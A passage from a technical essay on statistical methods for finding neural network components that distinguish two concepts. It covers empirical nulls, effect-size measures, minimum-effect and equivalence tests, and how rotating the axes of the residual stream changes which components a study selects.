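Several of Efron's explanations for a wide peak also apply to neural networks. The two groups of patients may have differed in age or general health, much as prompts about cats and dogs may differ in length. The tumour samples in the breast cancer study were correlated in batches of four, so there were fewer independent observations than patients. Prompts that share a template have the same problem. A wide peak can also come from many real but small effects. Shuffling the labels does not detect any of these causes. In the breast cancer data, it gave almost exactly the theoretical null distribution.

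The empirical null keeps working as the sample grows. If the true values of $d$ in the bulk of the layer have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around zero, a component with true difference $d$ has an expected rescaled value of

$$\frac{d\sqrt{n/2}}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2 n/2}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{d}{\tau} \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, the test statistic for a component with $d = 0.05$ never exceeds about 1, however many prompts the researcher collects. For a component with $d = 0.5$, it reaches 4.5 with 200 prompts per concept and approaches 10 with more. Efron describes a similar case in which 99% of effects are tiny and 1% are large. With enough data, tests against the theoretical null reject every hypothesis, while tests against the empirical null still identify the 1%.

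In the layer from the table, a test against the empirical null would flag almost no coordinates at any sample size, because all the coordinates follow the same bell curve. This is the right result if the goal is to find unusual coordinates. The layer as a whole still distinguishes the concepts, since the projection onto the concept's direction has $d = 3.2$.

The empirical null is like the earlier comparison with arbitrary pairs of concepts, except that the controls are the other components of the layer. It needs no extra prompts, but researchers can't use it to test whether cats and dogs differ more than other pairs do.

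### When most components are interesting

The method assumes that most components near the centre of the histogram are uninteresting. Efron suggests that interesting cases should make up no more than 10% of the total. He calculated that if 90% of true effects are exactly zero, the other 10% can widen the central peak to a standard deviation of at most 1.04. A standard deviation of 1.2 would require nearly 30% of the effects to be nonzero. If the standard deviation is well above 1.04, either something uninteresting has widened the null or a large part of the layer is responding.

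The choice between these interpretations can depend on which effects the researcher considers interesting, which the data can't determine. Efron studied 444 combinations of HIV drugs and possible mutation sites in the virus, and the central peak of the results had a standard deviation of 1.20. In his best-fitting model, 61% of the true effects were zero, 11% were far from zero and 29% were in between. If the in-between effects count as interesting, the theoretical null is correct and about 174 combinations are interesting. If they don't, the correct null is almost identical to the empirical one.

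For some contrasts, the assumption is simply false. Suppose a researcher compares English with Chinese text and the true values of $d$ have a standard deviation of 1 across the layer. A component with $d = 1.5$ separates the languages well, but it lies only 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, so the empirical null would not report it. In the cat and dog example, the same $d$ would be 30 standard deviations out. It therefore helps to publish the width of the peak in units of $d$ along with the list of components. For independent inputs, the spread of true differences in the bulk is roughly

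$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 - 1}\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

A reader who sees $\tau = 1$ will know that "uninteresting" components in that layer can still have large differences.

The bell curve can also fit badly. Sparse autoencoder features that are inactive on nearly every prompt would put a tall spike at zero, which could make the fitted null far too narrow. Even when the curve fits well, estimating the null reduces precision. In Efron's simulations, it made estimates of the false discovery rate two to three times as uncertain near the usual cutoff.

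### Taking the top 1%

Ranking the components and keeping a fixed share, as several of the studies described earlier do, does not control any error rate. If a layer of 4,096 components has no true differences, all 41 in the top 1% are false positives. If 400 of the components have large differences, the top 41 may all be genuine, but the list omits at least 359 of the 400.

A researcher can estimate the error rate of such a list from the p-value of the last component on it. If the list has 41 components and the last has $p = 0.001$, about $4096 \times 0.001 \approx 4$ components would have a p-value that low by chance, so about 10% of the list may be false positives. If the last has $p = 0.01$, chance alone could account for the entire list. The p-values should come from an empirical null or another null that could be true, or the estimate will again shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

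A fixed share is still useful for choosing candidates when the number of components matters more than their significance. A researcher who has time to examine 41 components by hand should probably start with the top 41. Ablation experiments that compare layers or models may also need to remove the same number of components from each.

### Would the same components come up again?

Controlling the false discovery rate does not make a list of discoveries repeatable. Efron analysed 6,033 genes in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy men. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 60 genes at a target rate of 10%, although he estimated that more than 400 had real differences. Most of these differences were too weak to detect reliably, so he expected a repeat of the study to give a list of similar length that barely overlapped with the first.

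Repeatability therefore needs its own check. One option is to select components separately on two halves of the inputs and compare the selections, as in the earlier study of grammar units. Two random selections of 1% of the components would share about 1% of their members, far less than the overlap in that study.

Another option is the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on samples drawn with replacement from the original inputs. Yan and colleagues used it on neurons in image networks. For each neuron, they reran a method that labels the neuron with its best-matching concept on 100 bootstrap samples of images, and recorded how often the most common label came up.

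| Network | NetDissect | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

NetDissect, a published labelling method, produced the most stable labels of any method on one network and the least stable on another, so a method's reliability on one model is poor evidence of its reliability on another. On ConvNeXt-Base, covering 90% of the runs took an average of seven different concepts.

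These figures describe which concept is assigned to a given neuron. The same procedure could also measure which neurons a study would pick for a given concept. A researcher could resample the prompts 100 times, select the top 1% of components each time, and report how often each component is selected. If the prompts share templates, she should resample whole templates. The result would show whether the selection depends on the particular sample, but a component that responded only to prompt length could still be selected every time.

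### Selected components look stronger than they are

A component can reach the top of a ranking because its true difference is large or because its sampling error happened to point the same way. The top components usually have some of both, so their observed differences are too large on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the true values of $d$ have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around zero and follow a bell curve, the expected true difference of a component is

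$$E[d \mid d_{\text{obs}}] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 2/n}\; d_{\text{obs}}$$

where $d_{\text{obs}}$ is its observed difference. In the layer with $\tau = 0.05$ and 50 inputs per concept, the top 1% of coordinates have an average observed difference of about 0.60 in size. Their average true difference in the same direction is about 0.035, which is 17 times smaller. With 20,000 inputs per concept, the two averages are about 0.15 and 0.14.

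Bennett and colleagues stress that this overstatement is a separate problem from multiple testing. Correcting the threshold does not solve it and can make it worse. With 50 inputs per concept, a component needs an observed $d$ of about 0.92 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. If its true $d$ is 0.5, it will pass only when the sample exaggerates the difference by at least 84%.

The solution is to measure the selected components on inputs that were not used to select them. The researcher splits her prompts in two, ranks the components on the first half, and computes $d$ for the chosen ones on the second half. The sampling errors in the second half are independent of those in the first, so they don't systematically exaggerate $d$ for the chosen components. As with any split, prompts from the same template must stay in the same half.

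Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for each step, but it also reduces the number of tests in the second half. If the researcher picks 41 candidates using the first half, the Bonferroni correction on the second half covers only 41 tests, which lowers the threshold for $|z|$ from 4.37 to about 3.2. She can use a loose threshold to pick the candidates, because she tests them again on the second half. If she also chooses the layer or the pooling rule because it gave the largest differences, she has to make that choice using only the first half.

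## How large must a difference be?

With enough inputs, a component with $d = 0.05$ passes even a Bonferroni threshold. Someone who thinks 0.05 is too small to report has to choose a measure of size, pick a minimum value for it, and test whether the true difference exceeds that minimum.

### Measures of size

The raw difference and $d$ both compare means. Three other common measures compare the whole distributions of activations.

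- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random input from set A has a higher activation than a random input from set B, with ties counting as half.
- **Cliff's delta** is the probability that the input from A has the higher activation, minus the probability that the input from B does. It equals $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$.
- **Overlap** is the share of area that the two distributions have in common.

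If the activations on both concepts follow bell curves with the same spread, all three depend only on $d$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the gap between two random inputs, one from each set, has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single input.

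| $d$ | AUROC | Cliff's delta | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 32% |

Psychologists conventionally call a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at $d = 0.8$, if someone took one prompt about cats and one about dogs and guessed that the one with the higher activation was about cats, they would be wrong 29% of the time.

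The measures can disagree when the distributions have other shapes. If a component has the same mean on both concepts but twice the spread on one, $d$ is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, but the overlap is only 68%, about the same as for $d = 0.8$. AUROC and Cliff's delta depend only on the order of the activations, so one enormous value can't distort them. For the same reason, they barely change once the two sets are fully separated, so they are nearly identical for $d = 5$ and $d = 10$.

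### How the spread affects a ranking

Large language models often have a few coordinates with a much wider spread than the rest, and these dominate any ranking by raw difference. In the earlier layer, 100 of the 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of 10 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true values of $d$ have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, so neither group separates the concepts better. The raw differences are then ten times as large in the group of 100. Those 100 coordinates account for about 71% of the squared length of the difference vector and fill the top 1% of the ranking. An ordinary coordinate with $d = 0.8$ would rank about 43rd, behind some coordinates with $d$ as low as 0.08.

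Dividing by the spread solves this problem, but it can give a tiny difference a large effect size. A component with a raw difference of 0.004 and a spread of 0.002 has $d = 2$, although its activation hardly changes. If its activations are near 1.5 and stored in bfloat16, where neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, the apparent spread may come mostly from rounding.

A small sample can also make the spread look tiny by chance. Geneticists have this problem because they often compare thousands of genes using only a few animals. Vaes, Khan and Mombaerts (2014), in *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold*, describe the usual remedy, which is to pull each gene's variance towards a value estimated from all the genes. In the notation used here, the adjusted variance is

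$$\tilde{s}_j^2 = \frac{\nu_0 s_0^2 + \nu_j s_j^2}{\nu_0 + \nu_j}$$

where $s_0^2$ is the typical variance, $\nu_j$ is the number of degrees of freedom behind the component's own variance, and $\nu_0$ sets the strength of the pull. The remedy does not always help. On data simulated to resemble their own, Vaes and colleagues got fewer false discoveries from unadjusted variances.

With hundreds of prompts, the adjustment has little effect, because $\nu_j$ is much larger than $\nu_0$. If a component's spread is still tiny in a large sample, the component does vary that little. The researcher can then set a floor for the spread, or require a minimum raw difference as well as a minimum $d$.

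The choice between raw and standardised differences can change a study's conclusions. In *Topconfects*, Harrison, Pattison and colleagues (2019) compared tumours with normal tissue from 97 breast cancer patients. Of 17,932 genes, 13,784 were significant at a false discovery rate of 5%, so the ranking mattered more than the test. When they ranked genes by p-value, the top biological processes all concerned cell division and DNA packaging. When they ranked genes by a cautious estimate (explained below) of the size of the change in activity, the top processes included signalling between cells and blood vessel growth.

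They attribute most of this to the difference between standardised and raw effects, because ranking by p-value is nearly the same as ranking by $d$. The studies described earlier that keep the top 1% of components by $t$ also, in effect, rank by $d$.

Harrison and colleagues prefer raw changes for genes because these have meaningful units, such as a doubling of activity. Activations have no such units, so $d$ is the better default for measuring how well a component separates two concepts. A neuron's raw difference multiplied by the length of its output weight vector is a better measure of how much it passes on to the rest of the network. This product is the size of the shift that the neuron adds to the layer's output.

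### Firing rate and magnitude in sparse features

The mean activation of a sparse autoencoder feature is the share of inputs on which it is active multiplied by its average activation on those inputs. A feature that is active on 2% of cat prompts with an average of 10 has a mean of 0.2, and so does one that is active on 40% of them with an average of 0.5. If neither is active on dog prompts, both have a raw difference of 0.2 between the two concepts.

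Suppose a feature takes the same value $a$ on a share $p$ of cat prompts and is zero on everything else. Then

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}, \qquad \text{Cliff's delta} = p$$

If a feature is active at a constant value $a$ on a fraction $p$ of cat prompts and never on dog prompts, Cohen's $d$ does not depend on $a$. It is the same whether the feature is active at 0.1 or at 100. With $p = 0.3$, the feature misses 70% of cat prompts. Its $d$ is 0.93, which is conventionally large, but its Cliff's delta is only 0.30. It therefore makes sense to report the firing rate on each concept and the average activation when active, alongside any single effect size.

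In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They computed each feature's $d$ between tasks that involved a concept and tasks that did not, then multiplied it by the feature's firing rate, the share of samples on which it was active. This presumably keeps features that are active on only a handful of samples from ranking highest by chance.

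The score also favours common features over specific ones. With equal numbers of cat and dog prompts, the feature above is active on 15% of all prompts and scores $0.93 \times 0.15 = 0.14$. A feature that is active on every prompt and has $d = 0.2$ scores 0.2, although it is much worse evidence that a prompt is about cats. The score also only ranks features and doesn't determine where the cut-off should be.

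### A large difference can go with a wrong label

None of these measures shows whether a concept is a good description of what a component responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics that researchers use to score such descriptions. One check removed half of the concept's labels at random, as if the description were too narrow, and another added labels, as if it were too broad. A reliable metric should give a clearly lower score in both cases. Only five metrics passed both checks. AUROC and the difference in mean activation were among those that failed.

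This can happen when a concept is rare. Suppose 1% of inputs contain the concept, and a component has an activation of 3 on those inputs and 0 on all others. The table shows the effect of removing half of the labels.

| Metric | Correct labels | Half the labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | 3 | 2.985 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.997 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 |

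The inputs that lost their labels now count as examples without the concept, but they are too few to change the average over such examples much. Correlation and intersection over union (the number of inputs with both the label and a high activation, divided by the number with either) both passed the checks.

Wrong labels would matter more with two concept sets of equal size. If half of the cat prompts were mislabelled as dog prompts, the difference would fall from 3 to 2 and AUROC would fall to 0.83. But a comparison of cats with dogs also leaves out other concepts, such as horses and cars. A component with $d = 2$ between cats and dogs may respond just as strongly to many untested things.

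### Testing against a minimum

Suppose a researcher decides that a difference below $d_0$ is too small to matter. Her null hypothesis is then that the true difference lies between $-d_0$ and $d_0$. McCarthy and Smyth introduced a test of this kind, called TREAT, for gene activity in 2009.

To calculate a p-value, one has to assume a particular true difference. The test assumes the value in the range that makes a large observed difference most likely, which is $d_0$ itself. If the observed difference is $d_{\text{obs}}$ and its standard error is $\mathrm{SE}$, there are two ways to get a result at least as large:

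- The observed difference could be above $|d_{\text{obs}}|$, which is $(|d_{\text{obs}}| - d_0)/\mathrm{SE}$ standard errors above the assumed true value.
- It could be below $-|d_{\text{obs}}|$, which is $(|d_{\text{obs}}| + d_0)/\mathrm{SE}$ standard errors below it.

Adding the two probabilities gives the formula, which Harrison and colleagues restate in terms of gene activity:

$$p = \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|d_{\text{obs}}| - d_0}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)\right] + \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|d_{\text{obs}}| + d_0}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)\right]$$

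$F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the $t$ distribution, which is almost the same as $\Phi$ for large samples. With $d_0 = 0$, the formula gives the ordinary two-sided test.

For example, suppose a component has $d_{\text{obs}} = 0.5$ with 400 inputs per concept, and the minimum is 0.3. The standard error of $d$ is about $\sqrt{2/400} = 0.071$, ignoring the uncertainty in the spread, which adds about 3% to the squared standard error here. $d_{\text{obs}}$ is 2.83 standard errors above the minimum, so the first term is 0.0023. The second is practically zero, so $p = 0.0023$. An ordinary test would give a p-value of about $10^{-12}$. With only 50 inputs per concept, the standard error would be 0.2 and the minimum-effect p-value would be 0.16.

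To reach $p < 0.05$, the observed $d$ has to exceed the minimum by about 1.64 standard errors. If the minimum is 0.3, the observed $d$ has to be about 0.63 with 50 inputs per concept, 0.42 with 400 and 0.31 with 40,000. A component with an observed $d$ of 0.29 fails however many inputs are used. Only independent inputs count towards $n$.

The smallest significant result is larger than the minimum being tested, which affects how to choose the minimum. Chen, Lun and Smyth (2016), in *From reads to genes to pathways*, compared gene activity in the mammary glands of pregnant and lactating mice. An ordinary test at a false discovery rate of 5% found 5,245 genes. Testing for a change of more than 1.5-fold left 1,123, all with observed changes of more than about 1.7-fold. They advise setting the minimum at the change below which a gene is definitely of no interest, not the change at which it becomes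 interesting.

The test is also conservative because it assumes a true difference at the edge of the range, while most components lie well inside it. *edgeR v4* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that averages the error rate instead of taking its maximum, which gives more power while still controlling the false discovery rate.

### One simulated layer under five rules

To compare the methods, imagine a layer of 4,096 components. For 4,000 of them, the true values of $d$ follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 96 all have $d = 0.8$. The table shows how many of the 4,000 would pass each test on average, assuming independent inputs.

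| Rule | 400 inputs per concept | 40,000 inputs per concept |
|---|---|---|
| $p < 0.05$ | 1,030 | 3,560 |
| Bonferroni | 46 | 3,030 |
| Minimum effect of 0.3, $p < 0.05$ | 3 | 8 |
| Empirical null, $p < 0.05$ | 200 | 200 |
| Empirical null with Bonferroni | 0 | 0 |

All 96 components with $d = 0.8$ pass every test at both sample sizes. The methods differ only in how many other components they add to the list.

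The minimum-effect count rises from 3 to 8 because, with more inputs, the test detects more of the components whose true difference is above 0.3, of which there are about 11 among the 4,000. In contrast, the 200 components that pass the empirical null at $p < 0.05$ are just the outer 5% of the bell curve.

The minimum-effect test and the empirical null agree here because 0.3 is well outside the usual range for this layer. If the 4,000 differences had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, about 1,200 would pass the minimum-effect test with 40,000 inputs. The empirical null would still flag about 200 without correction, but with a Bonferroni correction it would miss almost all of the 96, because $d = 0.8$ would no longer be unusual enough to pass. The minimum-effect test finds components whose differences exceed a fixed size, while the empirical null finds those that differ from the rest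 of the layer.

### Filtering by p-value and then by size

A common shortcut is to run the ordinary test, correct for the number of tests, and then drop every component whose observed difference is below the minimum. This gives a much weaker guarantee than a minimum-effect test, although the two procedures look similar.

In the simulated layer with 400 inputs per concept, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target of 5% reports about 570 components. Dropping those with an observed $d$ below 0.3 leaves about 153. About 50 of these, a third of the list, have a true $d$ below 0.3, although the researcher set a false discovery rate of 5%. If she instead applies the same procedure to minimum-effect p-values, the list has about 96 components, almost exactly the 96 with $d = 0.8$. This list misses nearly all of the 11 components with a true $d$ only slightly above 0.3.

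The shortcut fails because far more components have a true $d$ just below 0.3 than just above it, and sampling error raises the estimates for some of the lower group above 0.3. Harrison and colleagues point out that the only guarantee about the genes that pass is that their changes aren't zero.

Filtering a list by the size of the observed difference can break the guarantee on its false discovery rate. Suppose a list of 100 components contains 5 with no true difference, and noise has made their observed differences large. A size filter might remove 80 components with real but small differences and keep all 5 false ones. Of the 20 components left, 25% would then be false discoveries. Chen, Lun and Smyth warn that combining significance and size cut-offs fails to control the false discovery rate and favours genes with low activity, whose measurements are noisier.

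Recent studies of neurons use similar combinations. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) looks for visual properties, such as a certain range of edge strength, that go with high neuron activation in image classifiers. It tests each pairing of a neuron and a property on new images. A pairing counts as validated if a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of activations in two groups, gives $p < 0.05$ and Cliff's delta is at least 0.330. Of 48,013 pairings, 22,332 were significant and 13,164 met both conditions, so the size requirement removed 41% of the significant results.

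The effect of the size requirement varied greatly between the five datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Significant pairings | Share that met the size requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 21,397 | 6,046 | 36% |
| OpenSprayer | about 10,000 | 3,888 | 56% |
| Oxford flowers | about 8,200 | 5,274 | 59% |
| Sugarcane | over 3,000 | 5,482 | 74% |
| WeedCrop | 2,822 | 1,642 | 99.9% |

The larger the dataset, the smaller the share of significant results that were also large. One would expect this if big samples make small differences significant, although the datasets also differ in other ways. The WeedCrop figure suggests that many of the comparisons in that dataset involved very small groups. If only eight images have a property, any significant result will have a Cliff's delta of about 0.33 or more.

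Dalal and colleagues applied the minimum to the observed Cliff's delta, so their rule has the weakness described above. The rule allowed groups of as few as three images. With a group that small and no true difference, Cliff's delta has a standard error of about 0.33, which is as large as the minimum.

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, confirmed a neuron's label if the neuron was active on at least 80% of images of the labelled concept and a Mann–Whitney test gave $p < 0.05$. Of 64 neurons, 25 met the first condition and 24 met both. The paper set no minimum difference, and the 80% rule doesn't limit how often a neuron is active on other images. One confirmed neuron, labelled "wardrobe and telephone", was active on 90% of matching images and 57% of the others.

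They did report effect sizes when they compared activations on real photographs with those on generated versions of the same scenes. The measure was the rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is similar to Cliff's delta but for paired data. One comparison gave a correlation of 0.66 with a p-value of about $10^{-65}$, and another gave 0.99 with a p-value of about $10^{-41}$. The weaker effect had the smaller p-value because it came from 885 pairs instead of 244. (The 0.99 is probably inflated, since that comparison used only neurons whose activation on the real photograph was close to their maximum, and almost any other image would give a lower value.)

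### Ranking by a confidence bound

A minimum-effect test requires a minimum, and it is often hard to justify 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.4. Harrison and colleagues avoid choosing one in advance. Their method, adapted to components, is:

1. Take a series of possible minimums, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on.
2. For each one, calculate the minimum-effect p-value of every component and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target of 5%.
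3. Give each component the largest minimum at which it still passes.
4. Rank the components by this value.

The result is a cautious estimate of each component's true difference. If a reader keeps only the components with estimates above some value, say 0.25, at most about 5% of them should have a true difference smaller than 0.25. This guarantee assumes that the components are independent, but it holds even if the reader chooses the value after seeing the estimates. In simulations with 15,000 genes, the error rates were below 5% because the underlying test is conservative.

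In the simulated layer with 400 inputs per concept, the list would look roughly like this.

| Cut | Components above the cut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 570 |
| 0.1 | 146 |
| 0.2 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 27 |

The number of components hardly changes between minimums of 0.2 and 0.4, so the choice within that range matters little. A real layer may not have such a clear gap. If the count fell steadily as the minimum rose, the choice of minimum would largely determine the length of the list, and publishing the whole ranking would be more informative than publishing one selection.

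When differences are standardised and each concept has the same number of inputs, every component has nearly the same standard error. Ranking components by their lower bounds then gives the same order as ranking them by $d$, but also provides a bound for each one. With raw differences, the order can change too. Suppose one component has a raw difference of 2 and a spread of 10, and another has a raw difference of 1.5 and a spread of 1. With 400 inputs per concept and no correction for multiple tests, their lower bounds are 0.84 and 1.38, so the second component ranks higher.

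The bounds also show when a sample is too small. When Harrison and colleagues repeated the breast cancer analysis with 10 of the 97 patients, one gene rose from 45th place to 3rd by chance. But the bounds for the top genes were much further below the observed changes than in the full dataset, so readers could tell that the observed sizes might be unreliable.

### Showing that a difference is small

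A non-significant test is poor evidence that a component does not distinguish two concepts. With 50 inputs per concept, an observed $d$ of 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.13, but the true $d$ could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.69.

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. Its null is that the true difference is at least $d_0$ in one direction or the other, and rejecting it supports the claim that the difference is smaller than $d_0$. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against $d_0$ and one against $-d_0$, and requires both to be significant. The larger of the two p-values is

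$$p = F\!\left(\frac{|d_{\text{obs}}| - d_0}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

An equivalent rule is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-d_0$ and $d_0$. For an observed $d$ of 0.05 and a limit of 0.2, $p$ is 0.23 with 50 inputs per concept and 0.017 with 400. With fewer than 136 inputs per concept, even an observed difference of zero would not show that the true difference is below 0.2. An 80% chance of showing this when the true difference is zero requires about 430 inputs per concept. Halving the limit quadruples both sample sizes.

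Running both tests sorts components into three groups. These are the figures for the 4,000 components in the simulated layer, with a limit of 0.3 and $p < 0.05$ for each test.

| Result | 400 inputs per concept | 40,000 inputs per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 0.3 | 3 | 8 |
| Smaller than 0.3 | 3,465 | 3,984 |
| Undecided | 532 | 8 |

Extra inputs mostly move components from "undecided" to "smaller than 0.3".

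### Choosing the minimum

The best way to set a minimum is probably to measure the model's differences between control pairs of concepts, such as violins and cellos, and use a high percentile of them. In the earlier example, 95% of a component's control differences were below about 0.74, so a minimum of 0.3 would have let through many ordinary differences. A minimum based on control pairs also adjusts automatically to the pooling rule and the unit of observation, both of which can change $d$.

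Researchers can also measure the effect of rewording by paraphrasing every cat prompt and computing $d$ between the originals and the paraphrases. If rewording shifts a component by 0.25, a difference of 0.2 between cats and dogs is smaller than the effect of wording alone. Paraphrases are easier to collect than control concepts, but they set a lower threshold. Most components would probably respond more to a change of subject than to a change of wording, so many would exceed the threshold for almost any pair of concepts.

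A researcher could also base the minimum on the model's behaviour, for example by shifting a component by increasing amounts and finding the smallest shift that noticeably changes the output. This is the most meaningful standard, but it takes many more runs, so it is more practical for a shortlist of components than for a whole layer.

A statistically small difference can have a large effect on behaviour. In one robot model, Grant and colleagues averaged activations over the 50 tokens that encode the robot's actions, then replaced them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction error was at most 5% on a normalised scale, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. This is a reason to describe a difference below the minimum as "small compared with control concepts" rather than "unimportant to the model".

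If the minimum difference is too high, the test misses real effects. Vaes and colleagues simulated genes with true changes of at least 1.5-fold. Testing against a minimum of 2.5 instead of 1.5 produced 90% fewer false discoveries but 50% more missed genes. As a compromise, they screened out genes using the higher value and then tested the rest against the lower one. This missed fewer genes than using 2.5 alone and produced fewer false discoveries than using 1.5 alone.

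They also tried setting a different minimum for each range of gene activity, because measurements of less active genes are noisier. For sparse features, the equivalent would be a separate minimum for each range of firing rates. Any minimum estimated from the data should come from inputs that the final test does not use, because otherwise the researcher could tune it to keep her favourite components.

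Many studies borrow the labels "small", "medium" and "large". A researcher can't adjust these labels to suit the results, but they aren't based on the model being studied. If the true values of $d$ in a layer have a standard deviation of 1, as they might for English and Chinese text, 62% of its components exceed the "medium" value of 0.5. In the earlier cat and dog layer, almost none would.

The labels are inconsistent between measures. Dalal and colleagues call a Cliff's delta small from 0.147, medium from 0.330 and large from 0.474. For bell curves with equal spread, these values correspond to $d = 0.26$, 0.60 and 0.90, whereas the usual cut-offs for $d$ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The cut-offs for Cliff's delta almost exactly match the share of their combined area that two such curves don't have in common, which is 0.148 at $d = 0.2$, 0.330 at $d = 0.5$ and 0.474 at $d = 0.8$. They therefore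 probably began as a measure of non-overlap, and someone later applied them to Cliff's delta. A component with $d = 0.55$ counts as medium by the usual cut-offs for $d$ but small by those for Cliff's delta.

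## Should components be tested one at a time or together?

The tests described so far examine one component at a time. For some kinds of component, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, so the same difference between two concepts can produce one significant component or none.

### Rotating the axes changes the list

Suppose a layer's 4,096 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 within a concept. Mean activations on cat and dog prompts differ by one standard deviation on the first coordinate and are equal on the others. With 200 inputs per concept, the first coordinate has an expected $t$ of $1 \times \sqrt{100} = 10$, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 4.37.

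Rotating the axes can spread the difference evenly over all 4,096 coordinates. Each new coordinate then gets 1/64 of the difference, or about 0.016, as with the concept shift described earlier. The new coordinates are also uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1, because the old ones were uncorrelated and had equal variances. Each therefore has an expected $t$ of about 0.16, and the number of significant components falls from one to zero.

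The concepts are exactly as far apart as before. With either set of axes, someone who knew the right direction could guess correctly 69% of the time, from a single activation vector, whether the prompt was about cats or dogs.

### Which coordinates are special

This matters less if the network's computation depends on the choice of axes, as it does with neurons. A neuron's nonlinear function acts on one number at a time, so rotating the numbers first changes the result, even if we rotate them back afterward. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees to get $(1.41, 0)$, ReLU doesn't change it, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied random rotations to the representations in image networks and found that retraining could not undo the loss of accuracy.

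There is a similar reason to test sparse autoencoder features one at a time, because rotating them would produce values that are no longer mostly zero. A projection onto a fitted direction doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because the direction rotates with the activations.

The coordinates of a layer's output have a much weaker claim. They belong to the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. A layer reads this vector $x$ by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. If $R$ is a rotation and $R^{\mathsf T}$ is its reverse, then

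$$(W R^{\mathsf T})(R x) = W x$$

so one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match, and the model's outputs stay the same. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model with 200 million parameters, and its performance barely changed.

They also found that real models don't use all the axes equally. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. When they trained models with a random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations, the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream, and the models performed as well as those trained without the rotation. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis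 in transformer*, supports this, since a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no special axes.

Separate training runs also seem to end up with different axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one run of Pythia-70m, a language model, and applied it to another run. The autoencoder's reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the reconstructions were nearly as good as on the original run. The fitted rotations looked like random ones. The largest models tested had only 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.

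The 131,072 "units" that AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked in Llama-3-8B are residual stream coordinates. A rotated copy of the model would produce the same text but could have a very different top 1% of units. The selection can still be repeatable in the original model, but a claim that the model stores language in a few places depends partly on the axes used to describe its residual stream.

### Hotelling's T²

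A joint test avoids this dependence by using all the components together. The classical one is Hotelling's $T^2$, which extends the $t$-test to vectors. With $n$ inputs per concept,

$$T^2 = \frac{n}{2}\, \Delta^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the vector of activation differences and $S$ is the covariance matrix within a concept, pooled over the two sets. If $S$ shows no correlation between components, $T^2$ is the sum of their squared $t$-statistics. Rotating the axes changes $\Delta$ and $S$ in ways that cancel out.

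The joint null hypothesis is that every component has the same mean on both concepts. If the activations follow bell curves with the same covariance for both concepts, then under this null

$$\frac{2n - D - 1}{D(2n-2)}\, T^2$$

follows an $F$ distribution with $D$ and $2n - D - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $D$ is the number of components.

The $T^2$ test can find a difference that no single component shows, as *Multivariate Comparison of Classification Algorithms* (2014) points out. Suppose two components have a correlation of 0.9 within each concept, and one is 0.2 standard deviations higher on cats while the other is 0.2 lower. With 50 inputs per concept, each has $|t| = 1$ and a p-value of about 0.32. But the two normally rise and fall together, so shifts in opposite directions are unusual, and $T^2$ is 20, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

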